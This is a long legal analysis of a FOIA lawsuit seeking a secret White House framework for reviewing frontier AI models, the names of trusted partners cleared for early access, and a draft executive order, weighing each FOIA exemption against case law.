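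The fourth condition is about harm, and the order sets three levels of classification according to how severe that harm could be. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD warned of "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the three but is closest to Top Secret.

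The framework is probably not Top Secret. The order normally allows people to see classified information only if an agency has cleared them, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need the information for their work. Some employees of AI companies hold clearances, but no press account of the meeting on 4 August describes officials checking for them. Axios reported that the companies had also received an earlier draft and sent back edits. Officials are unlikely to have circulated a Top Secret draft that way. But they may have classified the text later, or classified only some paragraphs.

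#### When officials classified it

The date matters because the order has a special rule for information that someone has already requested under FOIA. An agency can still classify it, but must do so document by document, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it. The framework is dated 31 July and Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August, so there are three possibilities:

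- **Officials classified it by 3 August.** The White House official who implied to Axios that day that the framework was unclassified was mistaken or speaking loosely, and officials showed a classified document to companies the next day.
- **They classified it between 3 and 7 August.** The official may have been right at the time, and the special rule doesn't apply.
- **They classified it after the request.** The special rule applies, and the government has to show that a sufficiently senior official was involved.

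The third possibility would look bad, but it would not defeat the government's claim. In *Goldberg v. Department of State* (1987), the appeals court in Washington let the State Department withhold ambassadors' questionnaire answers that it had classified only after receiving a request for them. ONCD's reply of 17 August offers a small clue about the date of any classification. In the sentence that Protect Democracy quoted to the court, ONCD blamed the delay on limited resources and did not mention classification, but agencies often leave exemptions out of such early replies.

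The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of material that needs no protection. Protect Democracy could argue that officials classified the text because critics were demanding it. It would need evidence of that motive, and the timing alone would probably not persuade a judge.

#### How far judges defer

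In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges in a FOIA case could not question whether officials had properly classified a record. Congress amended the law in 1974 to let judges read classified records in private and decide that question. Judges still give substantial weight to officials' predictions of harm. In *Larson v. Department of State* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required only that an agency's explanation be "logical or plausible".

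*Center for International Environmental Law v. Office of the US Trade Representative* (2013) shows how little the government can be required to prove to keep a document secret. An environmental group sought a document explaining how American negotiators interpreted a phrase in a proposed trade agreement. The negotiators had already given it to the other governments in the talks, which later collapsed. A trial judge found the government's account of the harm unconvincing and ordered the document's release, but the appeals court reversed, accepting the government's argument that disclosure could limit its flexibility in future negotiations.

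The government could make a stronger argument for withholding some of the framework. People briefed on the text told reporters that it covers secure storage and access logs during the 30-day review. Knowing where officials keep an unreleased model and how they guard it would help a foreign spy steal it. The government could also easily defend withholding any passage that repeats or hints at the NSA's threshold. The June order expressly classifies the process that produces the threshold, and a developer that knew the threshold might be able to design a model to stay just below it.

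Publishing the rest seems much less likely to cause grave damage. An instruction telling developers which office to contact doesn't help an attacker. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials planned a public event for August, which suggests they thought they could discuss some of the text openly.

#### What the official's remark and the meeting prove

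Protect Democracy argued in its motion that the June order classifies only the benchmarking and "does not contemplate" classifying the framework. The Next Web drew the same distinction. This is a fair reading of the order, but it does not settle whether the framework can be secret, because officials can classify a document under Executive Order 13526 without a separate order to do so.

The remark to Axios does not force the government to release anything either. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the appeals court held that an agency loses the right to withhold classified information if it has already officially made the same information public, in the same detail. An anonymous official's remark does not count as official disclosure, and this one revealed nothing about the framework's contents. The remark is still evidence that the text was unclassified on 3 August, though the government could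 reply that the official was speaking of unclassified "things" in general.

The meeting with the companies does not amount to public disclosure for the same reason. In *Muslim Advocates v. Department of Justice* (2011), the FBI had let civil rights groups read parts of its manual on domestic investigations but not keep copies. One of the groups later argued that the FBI could no longer withhold those parts. The judge disagreed because the groups could not point to a public record of the text. The White House also let the companies read its framework but not copy it. The FBI case concerned the exemption for law enforcement techniques, but the question of public disclosure was similar.

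The meeting is still awkward for the government. If officials showed the text to people without clearances, they either broke the classification rules or did not consider the text classified. The second is more likely for an event with several large companies. A judge could reasonably ask the government to explain what changed between 4 August and 30 October.

Protect Democracy also wrote in its complaint that it does not seek classified information, so the government could argue that a classified framework is outside the lawsuit. That argument would probably fail, because the request, as narrowed in September, expressly covers the text, and a judge has to decide whether the classification is proper.

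The government could answer most of these questions in a sworn declaration stating who classified the framework, when and at what level, and what clearances its readers held. If the declaration shows that officials classified the framework properly and plausibly explains how disclosure would cause harm, Protect Democracy will probably lose its claim to the classified passages.

### Exemption 3: does CISA 2015 protect it?

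Exemption 3 covers information "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute". A judge first asks whether the statute the government cites is the kind that Exemption 3 recognises, and then whether it covers the record. The government gets less deference here than on national security, because the judge is interpreting a law rather than predicting harm.

CISA 2015 clearly qualifies as an Exemption 3 statute. It requires agencies to withhold "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure shared with the Federal Government" under the Act, gives them no discretion, and cites Exemption 3 by number, as Congress has required of any new secrecy statute since 2009.

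The framework does not fit this description well, because a policy on how developers submit models for review is neither a cyber threat indicator nor a defensive measure. A cyber threat indicator describes a threat, such as a security flaw. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system, or to the information on it, to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. For example, if OpenAI told the government about an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, the report would be an indicator, and a filter that blocked the attack would be a defensive measure.

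Another reason the Act does not cover the framework is that the Act protects what others tell the federal government, and here officials wrote the document and showed it to companies.

The government's best argument is that some of the text came from the companies. Their comments on the draft might have described how attackers could misuse a model or how a developer defends its systems. If officials copied such details into the framework, CISA 2015 might still protect those details. The government could also argue that rules for guarding a model during review are defensive measures, since they protect a computer system and the statute's definition of a defensive measure includes a "procedure".

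Those arguments might justify withholding a sentence or a paragraph, but hardly seven pages. If "procedure" covered the whole framework, an agency could hide almost any cybersecurity policy by asking a company to comment on it first. Protect Democracy had already described the Act's protections in its complaint as a shield for "participants' information sharing". It was referring to GOLD EAGLE, but the point applies even more strongly to the framework, whose main purpose is not to share reports of flaws. To decide the claim, a judge would need to know which passages came from a company, whether they describe a specific threat or defence, and whether the company submitted them under the Act.

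The government might have had a stronger claim under the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which lets the NSA keep its activities secret. Courts have long accepted that law under Exemption 3, and it could plausibly cover passages on how the NSA director designates a model. Bot Mutiny reported only CISA 2015 as the basis for the claim. The government can probably still add another statute, since agencies generally have until the trial court rules to raise all their exemptions.

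### Exemption 5: is it a privileged government communication?

Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a private party suing the agency could not normally obtain. In practice, it lets an agency responding to a FOIA request withhold records covered by the government's legal privileges. Of the three privileges the index cites, deliberative process and presidential communications matter most for the framework. The third protects lawyers' advice, which is more likely to appear in the draft executive order, and nobody has suggested that the framework contains any.

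Protect Democracy can first argue that the framework is not an internal memorandum. Officials wrote it for developers to read and follow. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department were not internal, because the tribes were pressing their own claims to scarce water. AI companies also have their own interests in how the government reviews their models. *Klamath* does not settle the question, because it concerned letters sent to an agency rather than a document the agency wrote, but it makes it hard to treat the companies as part of the government's internal discussions.

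#### The deliberative process privilege

The deliberative process privilege protects the discussion that comes before a decision. Officials may hesitate to propose a bad idea, or to criticise a colleague's, if the public will soon read what they wrote. To qualify, a document must be predecisional, meaning it was written before the agency settled its position, and deliberative, meaning it formed part of the discussion.

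The leading recent case is *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). The Sierra Club wanted draft opinions by government biologists, which concluded that a proposed rule on power plants' cooling water would endanger protected species. The officials in charge never approved the drafts, and the Environmental Protection Agency changed its proposal. The Supreme Court let the government withhold them. It said that a document isn't final just because nothing came after it, and that a judge should ask whether the agency treated the document as its settled view.

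Most of the public evidence suggests that the framework was settled:

- A White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline".
- The companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan.
- In the index, the government labelled the other seven-page record a draft but not this one.
- Officials were still clearing trusted partners in September, after they had finished the text.

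Some evidence supports the government. Forlini described the text that companies reviewed on 4 August as "the current draft of the proposal". Mitchell reported two defences of the secrecy, the document's evolving nature and national security. If officials were still asking companies for changes and had not started to use the text, it could have been predecisional.

A plan to revise a policy doesn't make the current version a draft. If it did, agencies could keep nearly all their policies secret, because they eventually revise most of them. It matters more whether a senior official approved the text, whether officials used it to review a model, and whether a later version replaced it. The government has listed no later version.

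#### The rule against secret law

Even if the framework began as an internal document, the government can't use the deliberative process privilege to withhold rules that it applies, which lawyers call an agency's working law. This limit comes from *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears had asked for memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that hears disputes between employers and unions, told regional staff whether to file a complaint. The Supreme Court ordered the agency to release the memos that told staff not to file, because they explained a final decision. The agency could keep the memos that told staff to file, because its lawyers still had to argue those cases.

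The Court relied partly on another section of FOIA, which requires agencies to make their adopted policy statements public without waiting for a request. It would make little sense for Congress to require disclosure of a policy and also exempt it as a private discussion.

If the government replies that the framework cannot be working law because it is voluntary and binds nobody, the best answer is *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980). The department's regional lawyers had written memos for its auditors on how to apply petroleum price rules. The department argued that the memos were only informal advice, but its staff kept them on file and followed them in later cases. The appeals court in Washington ordered their release because an agency may not develop a body of "secret law".

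Under *Coastal States*, Protect Democracy would only have to show that officials consistently follow the framework when they decide which models to review or which partners to clear. It would not have to prove that companies are obliged to take part, because a developer can join a scheme voluntarily and still be subject to its rules afterwards. The government would have a better defence if the text only outlined options and officials decided each case as they liked.

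Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request for the framework in August. "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records," he told Mitchell, adding that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". If the framework is a final decision, the deliberative process privilege does not protect it. But an agency can withhold a record to protect the president's privilege, which covers final documents as well as drafts.

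#### The presidential communications privilege

The presidential communications privilege protects the president's ability to get confidential advice and make decisions in private. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the privilege also covers communications that the president's close advisers write or request while preparing advice for him. Unlike the deliberative process privilege, it protects a whole document, including the facts in it, so it would be more useful to the government.

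The government's strongest argument would be that the framework went to Trump, or to his closest advisers, for a decision. Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, is also an adviser to the president, and Congress made the National Cyber Director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The government has also claimed the privilege before for a document that an executive order required. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the Department of Homeland Security used it to withhold in full a report on screening foreign travellers, written under a 2017 order by Trump.

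That report was part of the work Trump had ordered on travel restrictions, and the 2017 order called for progress reports to him. The June order, by contrast, told agencies to design a framework and offer it to developers. The appeals court has refused to extend the privilege to everything agencies do on the president's behalf. In *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* (2004), it held that the privilege did not cover internal Justice Department pardon documents that never reached the president or his close advisers, even though only a president can grant a pardon.

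The privilege is also harder to claim for officials with two jobs. The court in *In re Sealed Case* limited it to work that advisers do in order to advise the president. If Kratsios handled the framework as head of OSTP, an agency subject to FOIA, the privilege should not apply just because he also advises Trump.

Protect Democracy's closest precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). In 2010 Obama signed a directive on global development, and the White House published a summary but not the text. The State Department withheld the text under the presidential communications privilege. Judge Ellen Huvelle of the Washington trial court read the directive in private and ordered its release. The directive was unclassified, and officials had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers so that agencies could carry it out. She objected to letting a president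 issue orders across the government without public oversight, which she called governance by "secret law".

Protect Democracy's case is stronger than the one over Obama's directive in two ways. Obama wrote and signed the directive himself, whereas agencies wrote the framework. The directive also stayed inside the government, while officials have shown the framework to companies. The government could respond that the directive told agencies what to do, while the framework only makes an offer to developers, and that Huvelle's ruling on the directive does not bind other judges. The ruling also would not help Protect Democracy against Exemption 1, because the directive was unclassified.

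#### What showing it to companies does to the privileges

Showing a document to a few outsiders usually does not affect its classification, but it can end a privilege, because a privilege protects a conversation only while it stays confidential. In *In re Sealed Case*, the court held that the White House had given up its privileges for the documents it had voluntarily revealed to outsiders, but not for related ones. Under that rule, officials may have lost both privileges for the version of the framework they showed on 4 August, but kept them for earlier drafts that stayed inside the government.

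The government would probably argue that it kept control of the text by letting nobody scan or photograph it. It could also compare the companies to consultants, whose advice agencies can sometimes treat as internal. That comparison would be hard to defend for companies whose products the government will review. The ban on copying shows officials wanted to keep the text from the public, but the companies had still read it.

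A judge would need to know what officials showed the companies. If they showed the seven-page document dated 31 July, the government would find it very hard to sustain its Exemption 5 claim. If they showed a summary or slides, the government might have kept its privilege over anything the companies did not see.

### Foreseeable harm

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA so that, even if an exemption applies, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Congress was responding to agencies that routinely used Exemption 5 to withhold harmless documents.

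The requirement matters little for Exemption 1, because officials already have to identify harm to national security when they classify something. It does not matter for Exemption 3, because another statute already forbids disclosure. But it could decide the claim under Exemption 5.

In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), journalists wanted records about the FBI's practice of impersonating members of the press. The appeals court in Washington required the FBI to give a "focused and concrete" explanation of how releasing the particular material would do harm in its context. It rejected general statements that disclosure might discourage frank discussion, and ordered the release of some drafts for which the FBI had not given the required explanation.

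ONCD knows about this requirement. Its general counsel wrote in the *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report* (Celestino, 2026) that the office's response letters confirm it has considered foreseeable harm. The court would not accept such a confirmation without the reasons behind it.

It is not obvious what those reasons would be. Releasing a finished framework would not reveal which official proposed a clause or who argued against it, and the framework is not a record of companies' comments. The government might still argue that companies will comment less frankly on future versions if the public can read the result, but anyone negotiating the terms of a government programme should expect those terms to become public eventually.

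### Which parts could the government release?

The government's claim that it cannot separate out any part of the seven pages for release is probably its weakest, because the Federal Register has already published much of what the framework is supposed to contain. A sentence stating that participation is voluntary, or that the government may have access for up to 30 days, would repeat the June order. Officials can't plausibly claim that publishing the same information again would damage national security.

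The classification rules also help Protect Democracy. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, usually paragraph by paragraph. If they marked the framework properly, they have already identified the parts that Exemption 1 does not cover. Missing marks would not automatically make the text public, but a judge might ask how carefully anyone had reviewed it.

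The presidential communications privilege is the main obstacle to a partial release because it protects whole documents. Without it, the government would have to review the seven pages passage by passage. The table gives a rough guess at what that review would produce, based on the order and on press accounts of the text.

| Likely content | Best ground for withholding it | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
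| Title, purpose and statements that repeat the June order | None that is convincing | High |
| How a developer contacts the government and asks for a review | Exemption 5, if the text was still a draft | Good |
| The reported exclusion of open models | Exemption 5, if the text was still a draft | Good |
| General criteria for choosing trusted partners | Exemption 1, if they reveal sensitive defence priorities | Fair |
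| How the government stores a model and controls access to it | Exemption 1 | Low |
| Anything that reveals the NSA's threshold or tests | Exemption 1 | Very low |

Some critics of the secrecy would accept a release of this kind. The coalition letter from ARI, an AI policy group, acknowledged there may be good reasons to withhold "some portions". Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, such as a model's computing power or general capabilities, so that developers could tell whether the government would review their model. FOIA cannot require the government to write such a measure, but it could require the release of one already in the text.

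In September, OSTP at least went through its records and left a few details legible, as Marcus found. The four agencies have not publicly explained why they could not do the same with the framework, which is much shorter.

Judges normally presume that an agency has released everything it can separate from the exempt material, but a requester can rebut that presumption with evidence. The appeals court in Washington also requires trial judges to decide whether any part can be released before they approve a withholding, even if nobody raises the question. The easiest way to do that here would be for the judge to read the seven-page framework in private.

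## Can the trusted partners' names and the legal basis be kept secret?

The government is withholding the framework, 28 messages that name trusted partners, and a draft executive order that it offers as the record on legal authority. It can plausibly argue for keeping some of the names secret as commercial information, but that argument is weaker for any partner that officials picked themselves or that has announced its own access. The government has a much stronger case for withholding the lawyers' discussion in the draft order. Protect Democracy's better argument about the legal basis is that the agencies should have found a more recent record.

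### Who has had early access

The best-known partner list is older than the June order, and Anthropic drew it up itself. On 7 April 2026 the company offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only cybersecurity programme. Boston Global Forum's *BGF Mythos Report* names eleven of them: the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. More than forty other organisations responsible for critical software took part. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that its limit of about forty companies had excluded many organisations. His office published the letter with *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

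By early June about 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The export-control directive then cut everyone off from Mythos 5, and the government decided who could have it back. On 26 June it cleared more than 100 companies and institutions. Many were Fortune 500 companies and many came from Glasswing, a source told Reuters (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, Hiru News). The list also included government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

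About 20 companies received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the same day, so officials had cleared perhaps 120 organisations by the end of June, or fewer if some were on both lists. Some of the eleven companies named in April are probably among them, but the government has not confirmed any. Even less is known about partners cleared since officials finished the framework. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

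### What Exemption 4 protects

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". A "person" can be a company. Nobody has suggested that the partners' names are trade secrets, so the government has to show that they are commercial, confidential and obtained from a person.

A company's name is not automatically commercial information. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), the Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that helped it buy an execution drug. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the bureau had not shown the names to be commercial, even if the companies might lose business once they were publicly identified. The government has a better argument about an AI lab's customers, because a list of them would help a rival decide whom to approach.

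The leading case on confidentiality is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. A lower court ordered the department to release the figures because disclosure was unlikely to cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

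OpenAI has not published its list of approved partners, which suggests that it treats the list as private. It is harder to tell whether the government promised to protect the lists, because Bot Mutiny reported only that the labs submitted "confidential customer lists" to ONCD for national security purposes. An email in which an official made that promise would settle the question, but a label that ONCD added in October, after the lawsuit, would be much weaker evidence.

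In *WP Company v. Small Business Administration* (2020), a Washington trial judge ordered the government to name the businesses that had received emergency loans during the pandemic. The application form had warned borrowers that the government might release their names and loan amounts, so they had little basis for claiming they had been promised secrecy. The government probably told the AI labs that it would keep their information confidential.

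The government may also have to show foreseeable harm from disclosure, a requirement Congress added in 2016, after the newspaper in *Argus Leader* had made its request. The appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that, under Exemption 4, this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. A lab might fear that competitors would approach its customers. This is a reasonable fear for a small, specialised customer, but less convincing for Apple or Microsoft, which every AI company already knows about.

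Exemption 4 doesn't require a judge to weigh the public's interest in the names. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group FIRE, complained to Reuters in June that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Even a judge who agreed with Coleman would have to uphold the exemption if the names met its conditions.

### Did the names come from the labs?

Protect Democracy's best argument is that a government clearance is not information "obtained from a person". Suppose Anthropic sends ONCD the names of 150 customers and officials clear 110. Anthropic supplied the names, but it could not have supplied the decision to clear 110 of them, because officials had not yet made it.

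The appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). Bloomberg wanted to know which banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, and how much. The banks had applied for the loans, but the court held that the loan details came from the Federal Reserve's own decisions to lend. It rejected the Exemption 4 claim even though disclosure would reveal which banks had needed help.

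That ruling does not bind a judge in Washington. In *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979), the Washington appeals court let an agency withhold parts of its own documents that contained a contractor's information or would let a reader work it out. The government could reasonably argue that the same applies to the list of 110 cleared organisations, because it would reveal the names of 110 Anthropic customers.

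Public evidence suggests that officials made real choices. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let partners use Mythos 5 again, he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He could also change the approved list at any time, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

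A judge could therefore reasonably treat the list of cleared partners as a record of government action. But the partners are also the labs' customers, and no decision that binds the Washington trial court clearly settles which of these facts matters more. Protect Democracy would have a stronger case for obtaining the name of any organisation that officials added to a lab's list, since that name did not come from the lab. The government would also struggle to withhold the names of federal agencies as commercial information, because it doesn't need Anthropic to tell it which agencies use Mythos 5.

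### What if a partner announces its own access?

A trusted partner may want to tell investors and customers that the government trusted it with an advanced model. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a company cannot claim confidentiality for information that is already public. It makes little difference whether the partner or the lab published the partner's name, because the lab's rivals can read the announcement either way.

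However, the announcement has to match the withheld information. A bank that said in April it was testing Mythos Preview did not reveal that officials cleared the bank for Mythos 5 in June. Protect Democracy would have to collect partners' statements and show which model each statement was about. It would gain only the names of partners that had already identified themselves, though a judge might then ask why the government had claimed that every name was confidential.

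Protect Democracy would also have to defeat the claims under Exemptions 1 and 3. The Exemption 3 claim, which relies on CISA 2015, seems weak because a customer's name is neither a security threat nor a defence against one. The Exemption 1 claim is more serious. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to find organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool, and a partner's own announcement does not count as official disclosure.

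### Could the government release part of the messages?

Even if all the government's exemption claims over the names succeeded, it would still have to justify withholding the rest of the messages. With the names blacked out, the messages could still show the date of each clearance, the lab and model, the number of partners, the official responsible and any standard conditions. The number of partners would show whether the government is running a small pilot or a large access programme. Officials might have good reasons to hide some of these details, such as an unreleased model's name, but those reasons would not justify withholding all 46 pages.

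If the Commerce Department letter in the index is Lutnick's letter of 26 June, the government is withholding in full a document that several news outlets have quoted. A leak does not force an agency to release a document officially, but the government would have to explain how releasing sentences that competitors have already read could cause commercial harm.

If only the commercial details were confidential, the government could instead release the names and withhold the customers' contracts, contacts and plans for the model. The Department of Agriculture divided its records this way in *Argus Leader* before the case reached the Supreme Court.

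The labs could help resolve the dispute. An executive order President Reagan issued in 1987 generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so that it can object. A lab whose objection was rejected could sue to prevent the release. If a lab didn't object, the government would find it much harder to claim that disclosure would hurt the lab's business.

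### The privilege for government lawyers' advice

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. Government agencies can claim it too. When ONCD asks the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the president has the power to do something, ONCD is the client.

The discussion of legal authorities in the draft of 24 May seems to fit this description closely. But the privilege does not cover everything a lawyer works on. A lawyer's suggestion to move a paragraph or change a policy may involve no legal advice, and even legal advice is privileged only if the agency kept it confidential.

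The government can defend withholding most of the remaining text because it was part of the deliberations before Trump signed the order. That includes sentences that later appeared in the signed version. In *Dudman Communications v. Department of the Air Force* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected a draft official history because readers could compare it with the published version and see what the editors had changed. Someone who compared the May draft with the June order could likewise learn what the lawyers or the president had rejected.

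At least one change made before the signing is already public. The final order's 30-day limit replaced a proposed 90-day review, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq. It would be hard to identify much harm in releasing a passage that revealed only that change.

### When legal advice becomes policy

An agency can lose the right to keep legal advice secret if it adopts the advice as its own position. In *National Council of La Raza v. Department of Justice* (2005), officials had repeatedly cited an Office of Legal Counsel memo to justify a new policy that let state and local police enforce federal immigration law. The appeals court in New York ordered the department to release the memo, reasoning that it could not publicly rely on the advice and then call it a private discussion. The court applied this reasoning to both attorney-client privilege and the privilege for internal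 deliberations.

In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), a digital rights group sued to obtain an Office of Legal Counsel opinion on when the FBI could get telephone records without legal process. The federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold the opinion, even though the department's inspector general had discussed it in a published report and members of Congress had asked about it. The court reasoned that the office could tell the FBI what the law allowed but could not set FBI policy, and that the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own.

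The appeals court in New York reached a different result the same year in *New York Times v. Department of Justice*. The newspaper and the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the government's legal analysis for the drone strike in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen linked to al-Qaeda. Senior officials had publicly defended such strikes as legal, and the government had released a paper with much of the same reasoning. The court ordered the release of a redacted version of the classified memo because the government had given up its right to keep the legal analysis secret.

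These two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The FBI had avoided relying on the legal opinion, while officials had used the analysis of drone strikes to persuade the public. The New York court also relied on what the government had disclosed, and did not need to decide whether an agency had adopted the memo as policy.

On the public evidence, both decisions favour keeping the draft order secret. Officials have not publicly cited advice from the Office of Legal Counsel to defend the framework, and the government has not published a summary of any such advice. Trump adopted the text of the June order by signing it, but that did not make the lawyers' reasoning official policy. Protect Democracy would have a much better argument if an official told Congress that the office had found the framework lawful and explained why. Under the Washington decision, a passing mention of the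 advice would probably not be enough.

The government also has to describe the draft accurately. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the release of a memo to Attorney General William Barr about the investigation of Trump's links to Russia. The department had described the memo as advice on whether to prosecute Trump, but officials had already ruled that out and were discussing what to tell the public. A judge who read the May draft in private could check whether it contains as much legal advice as the government suggests in its index.

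### Can a May draft answer a question about an August framework?

Protect Democracy originally asked for records identifying the authority "relied upon to establish or operate" the framework. An unsigned draft from May does not fit that wording well, because officials could not have operated anything under it.

The wording agreed in September is looser, so a draft of the order that created both the framework and GOLD EAGLE might satisfy it. But that draft may describe a different scheme from the one the agencies finished in July, particularly if it still contained a 90-day review.

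If the agencies relied on the signed order alone, there may be no later record to find, so the useful legal question is whether they searched properly for one.

### How to contest the search

Under *Oglesby v. Department of the Army* (1990), the agencies must describe their search under oath and state that they searched all files likely to contain the records. Judges presume such statements are truthful, and Protect Democracy can't overcome that presumption merely by saying that more records must exist.

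ONCD wrote the October letter for all four agencies, but a description of its own search would not show that the other three had looked in the right places. Protect Democracy's *Proposed Order* (2026) had called for each agency to certify its search to the court separately. A judge would probably expect a declaration from each agency, or at least a detailed account of what each one did.

Protect Democracy could also point to specific leads that the agencies ignored. In 2017, in an earlier round of *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*, the Washington appeals court found that the FBI's search for records on agents who impersonated journalists was inadequate. The FBI had not searched its director's office, although the director had publicly defended the tactic.

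OSTP's September release showed that its director, Michael Kratsios, had joined discussions of the framework, so his email is an obvious place to search for legal advice on it. A source told CNBC in July that GOLD EAGLE would create a central government body to decide which partners got new models, according to Quartz (2026). The White House has not described GOLD EAGLE that way, but if the source was right, Treasury staff may have filed records on trusted partners under the clearinghouse's name.

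Agencies may also have to search officials' private accounts. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. OSTP* (2016), a former director of OSTP had kept work emails in an account at a research centre he used to run. The appeals court held that OSTP could not refuse to search for them just because they were on another organisation's system. Protect Democracy's August requests expressly included text messages and personal email accounts, so the group could ask whether the agencies searched any.

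Challenging an agency's search can turn up records even when the agency first says it has nothing to release. The Department of Homeland Security admitted that it had wrongly answered requests from the watchdog group American Oversight, and later searches found hundreds of pages of potentially relevant records, according to a March court filing in American Oversight (2026). In another case, the research group US Right to Know argued in a *Joint Status Report* in August that an intelligence agency should produce evidence about its search before the two sides wrote full briefs. That would save time here too, because Protect Democracy could drop the issue if the evidence were convincing.

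If a judge found the search inadequate, the judge would usually order a new one, and the agencies could claim exemptions for whatever they found. Even a perfect search of these four agencies would miss records that only the NSA or another agency holds, and Protect Democracy would need to file new requests for those.

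## Who wants the rules published, and what is said for keeping them closed?

The judge can decide only whether the law allows the agencies to withhold the framework, not whether publishing it would be good policy. Groups that rarely agree about technology have asked the White House to publish it.

### Who has asked for publication

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump in a letter to release the framework. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Other signers included the consumer group Public Citizen, an association of voice actors, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The groups wanted the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They called disclosure an "unequivocal duty" but did not name a law that imposes it.

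The signatories, which include the R Street Institute and the Center for American Progress, would probably use the text for different purposes. R Street's Adam Thierer objects that the arrangement burdens developers. Adam Conner, writing in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, wants Congress to regulate frontier models and perhaps let the president restrict them temporarily.

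Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, the day an official said the framework was finished. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked nine questions, including how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which laws they rely on and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In October, two Democratic senators pressed for answers about the industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

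Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing frontier models. She argued that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

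No large AI developer seems to have publicly asked for the framework's release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments of models and says that policy "can and should develop openly", but only as a general principle. Developers that have read the framework have little commercial reason to demand that their rivals see it too. They may also want to avoid annoying the officials who will review their next model.

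### The advantage of having read the rules

Publishing the rules would let developers prepare for review while they are still building a model, instead of having to guess what reviewers will ask for and perhaps losing weeks before a launch. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes the guesswork as a compliance cost that falls more heavily on companies left out of the talks. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. The coalition warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models.

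One reply is that most small companies don't need the rules. The framework reportedly covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, so a start-up that publishes its model's weights would have nothing to submit, and might even benefit from facing fewer obstacles than the leading companies. But some open-source developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and they did not know whether they could submit their own models to earn the same status. Publishing the text might settle that question.

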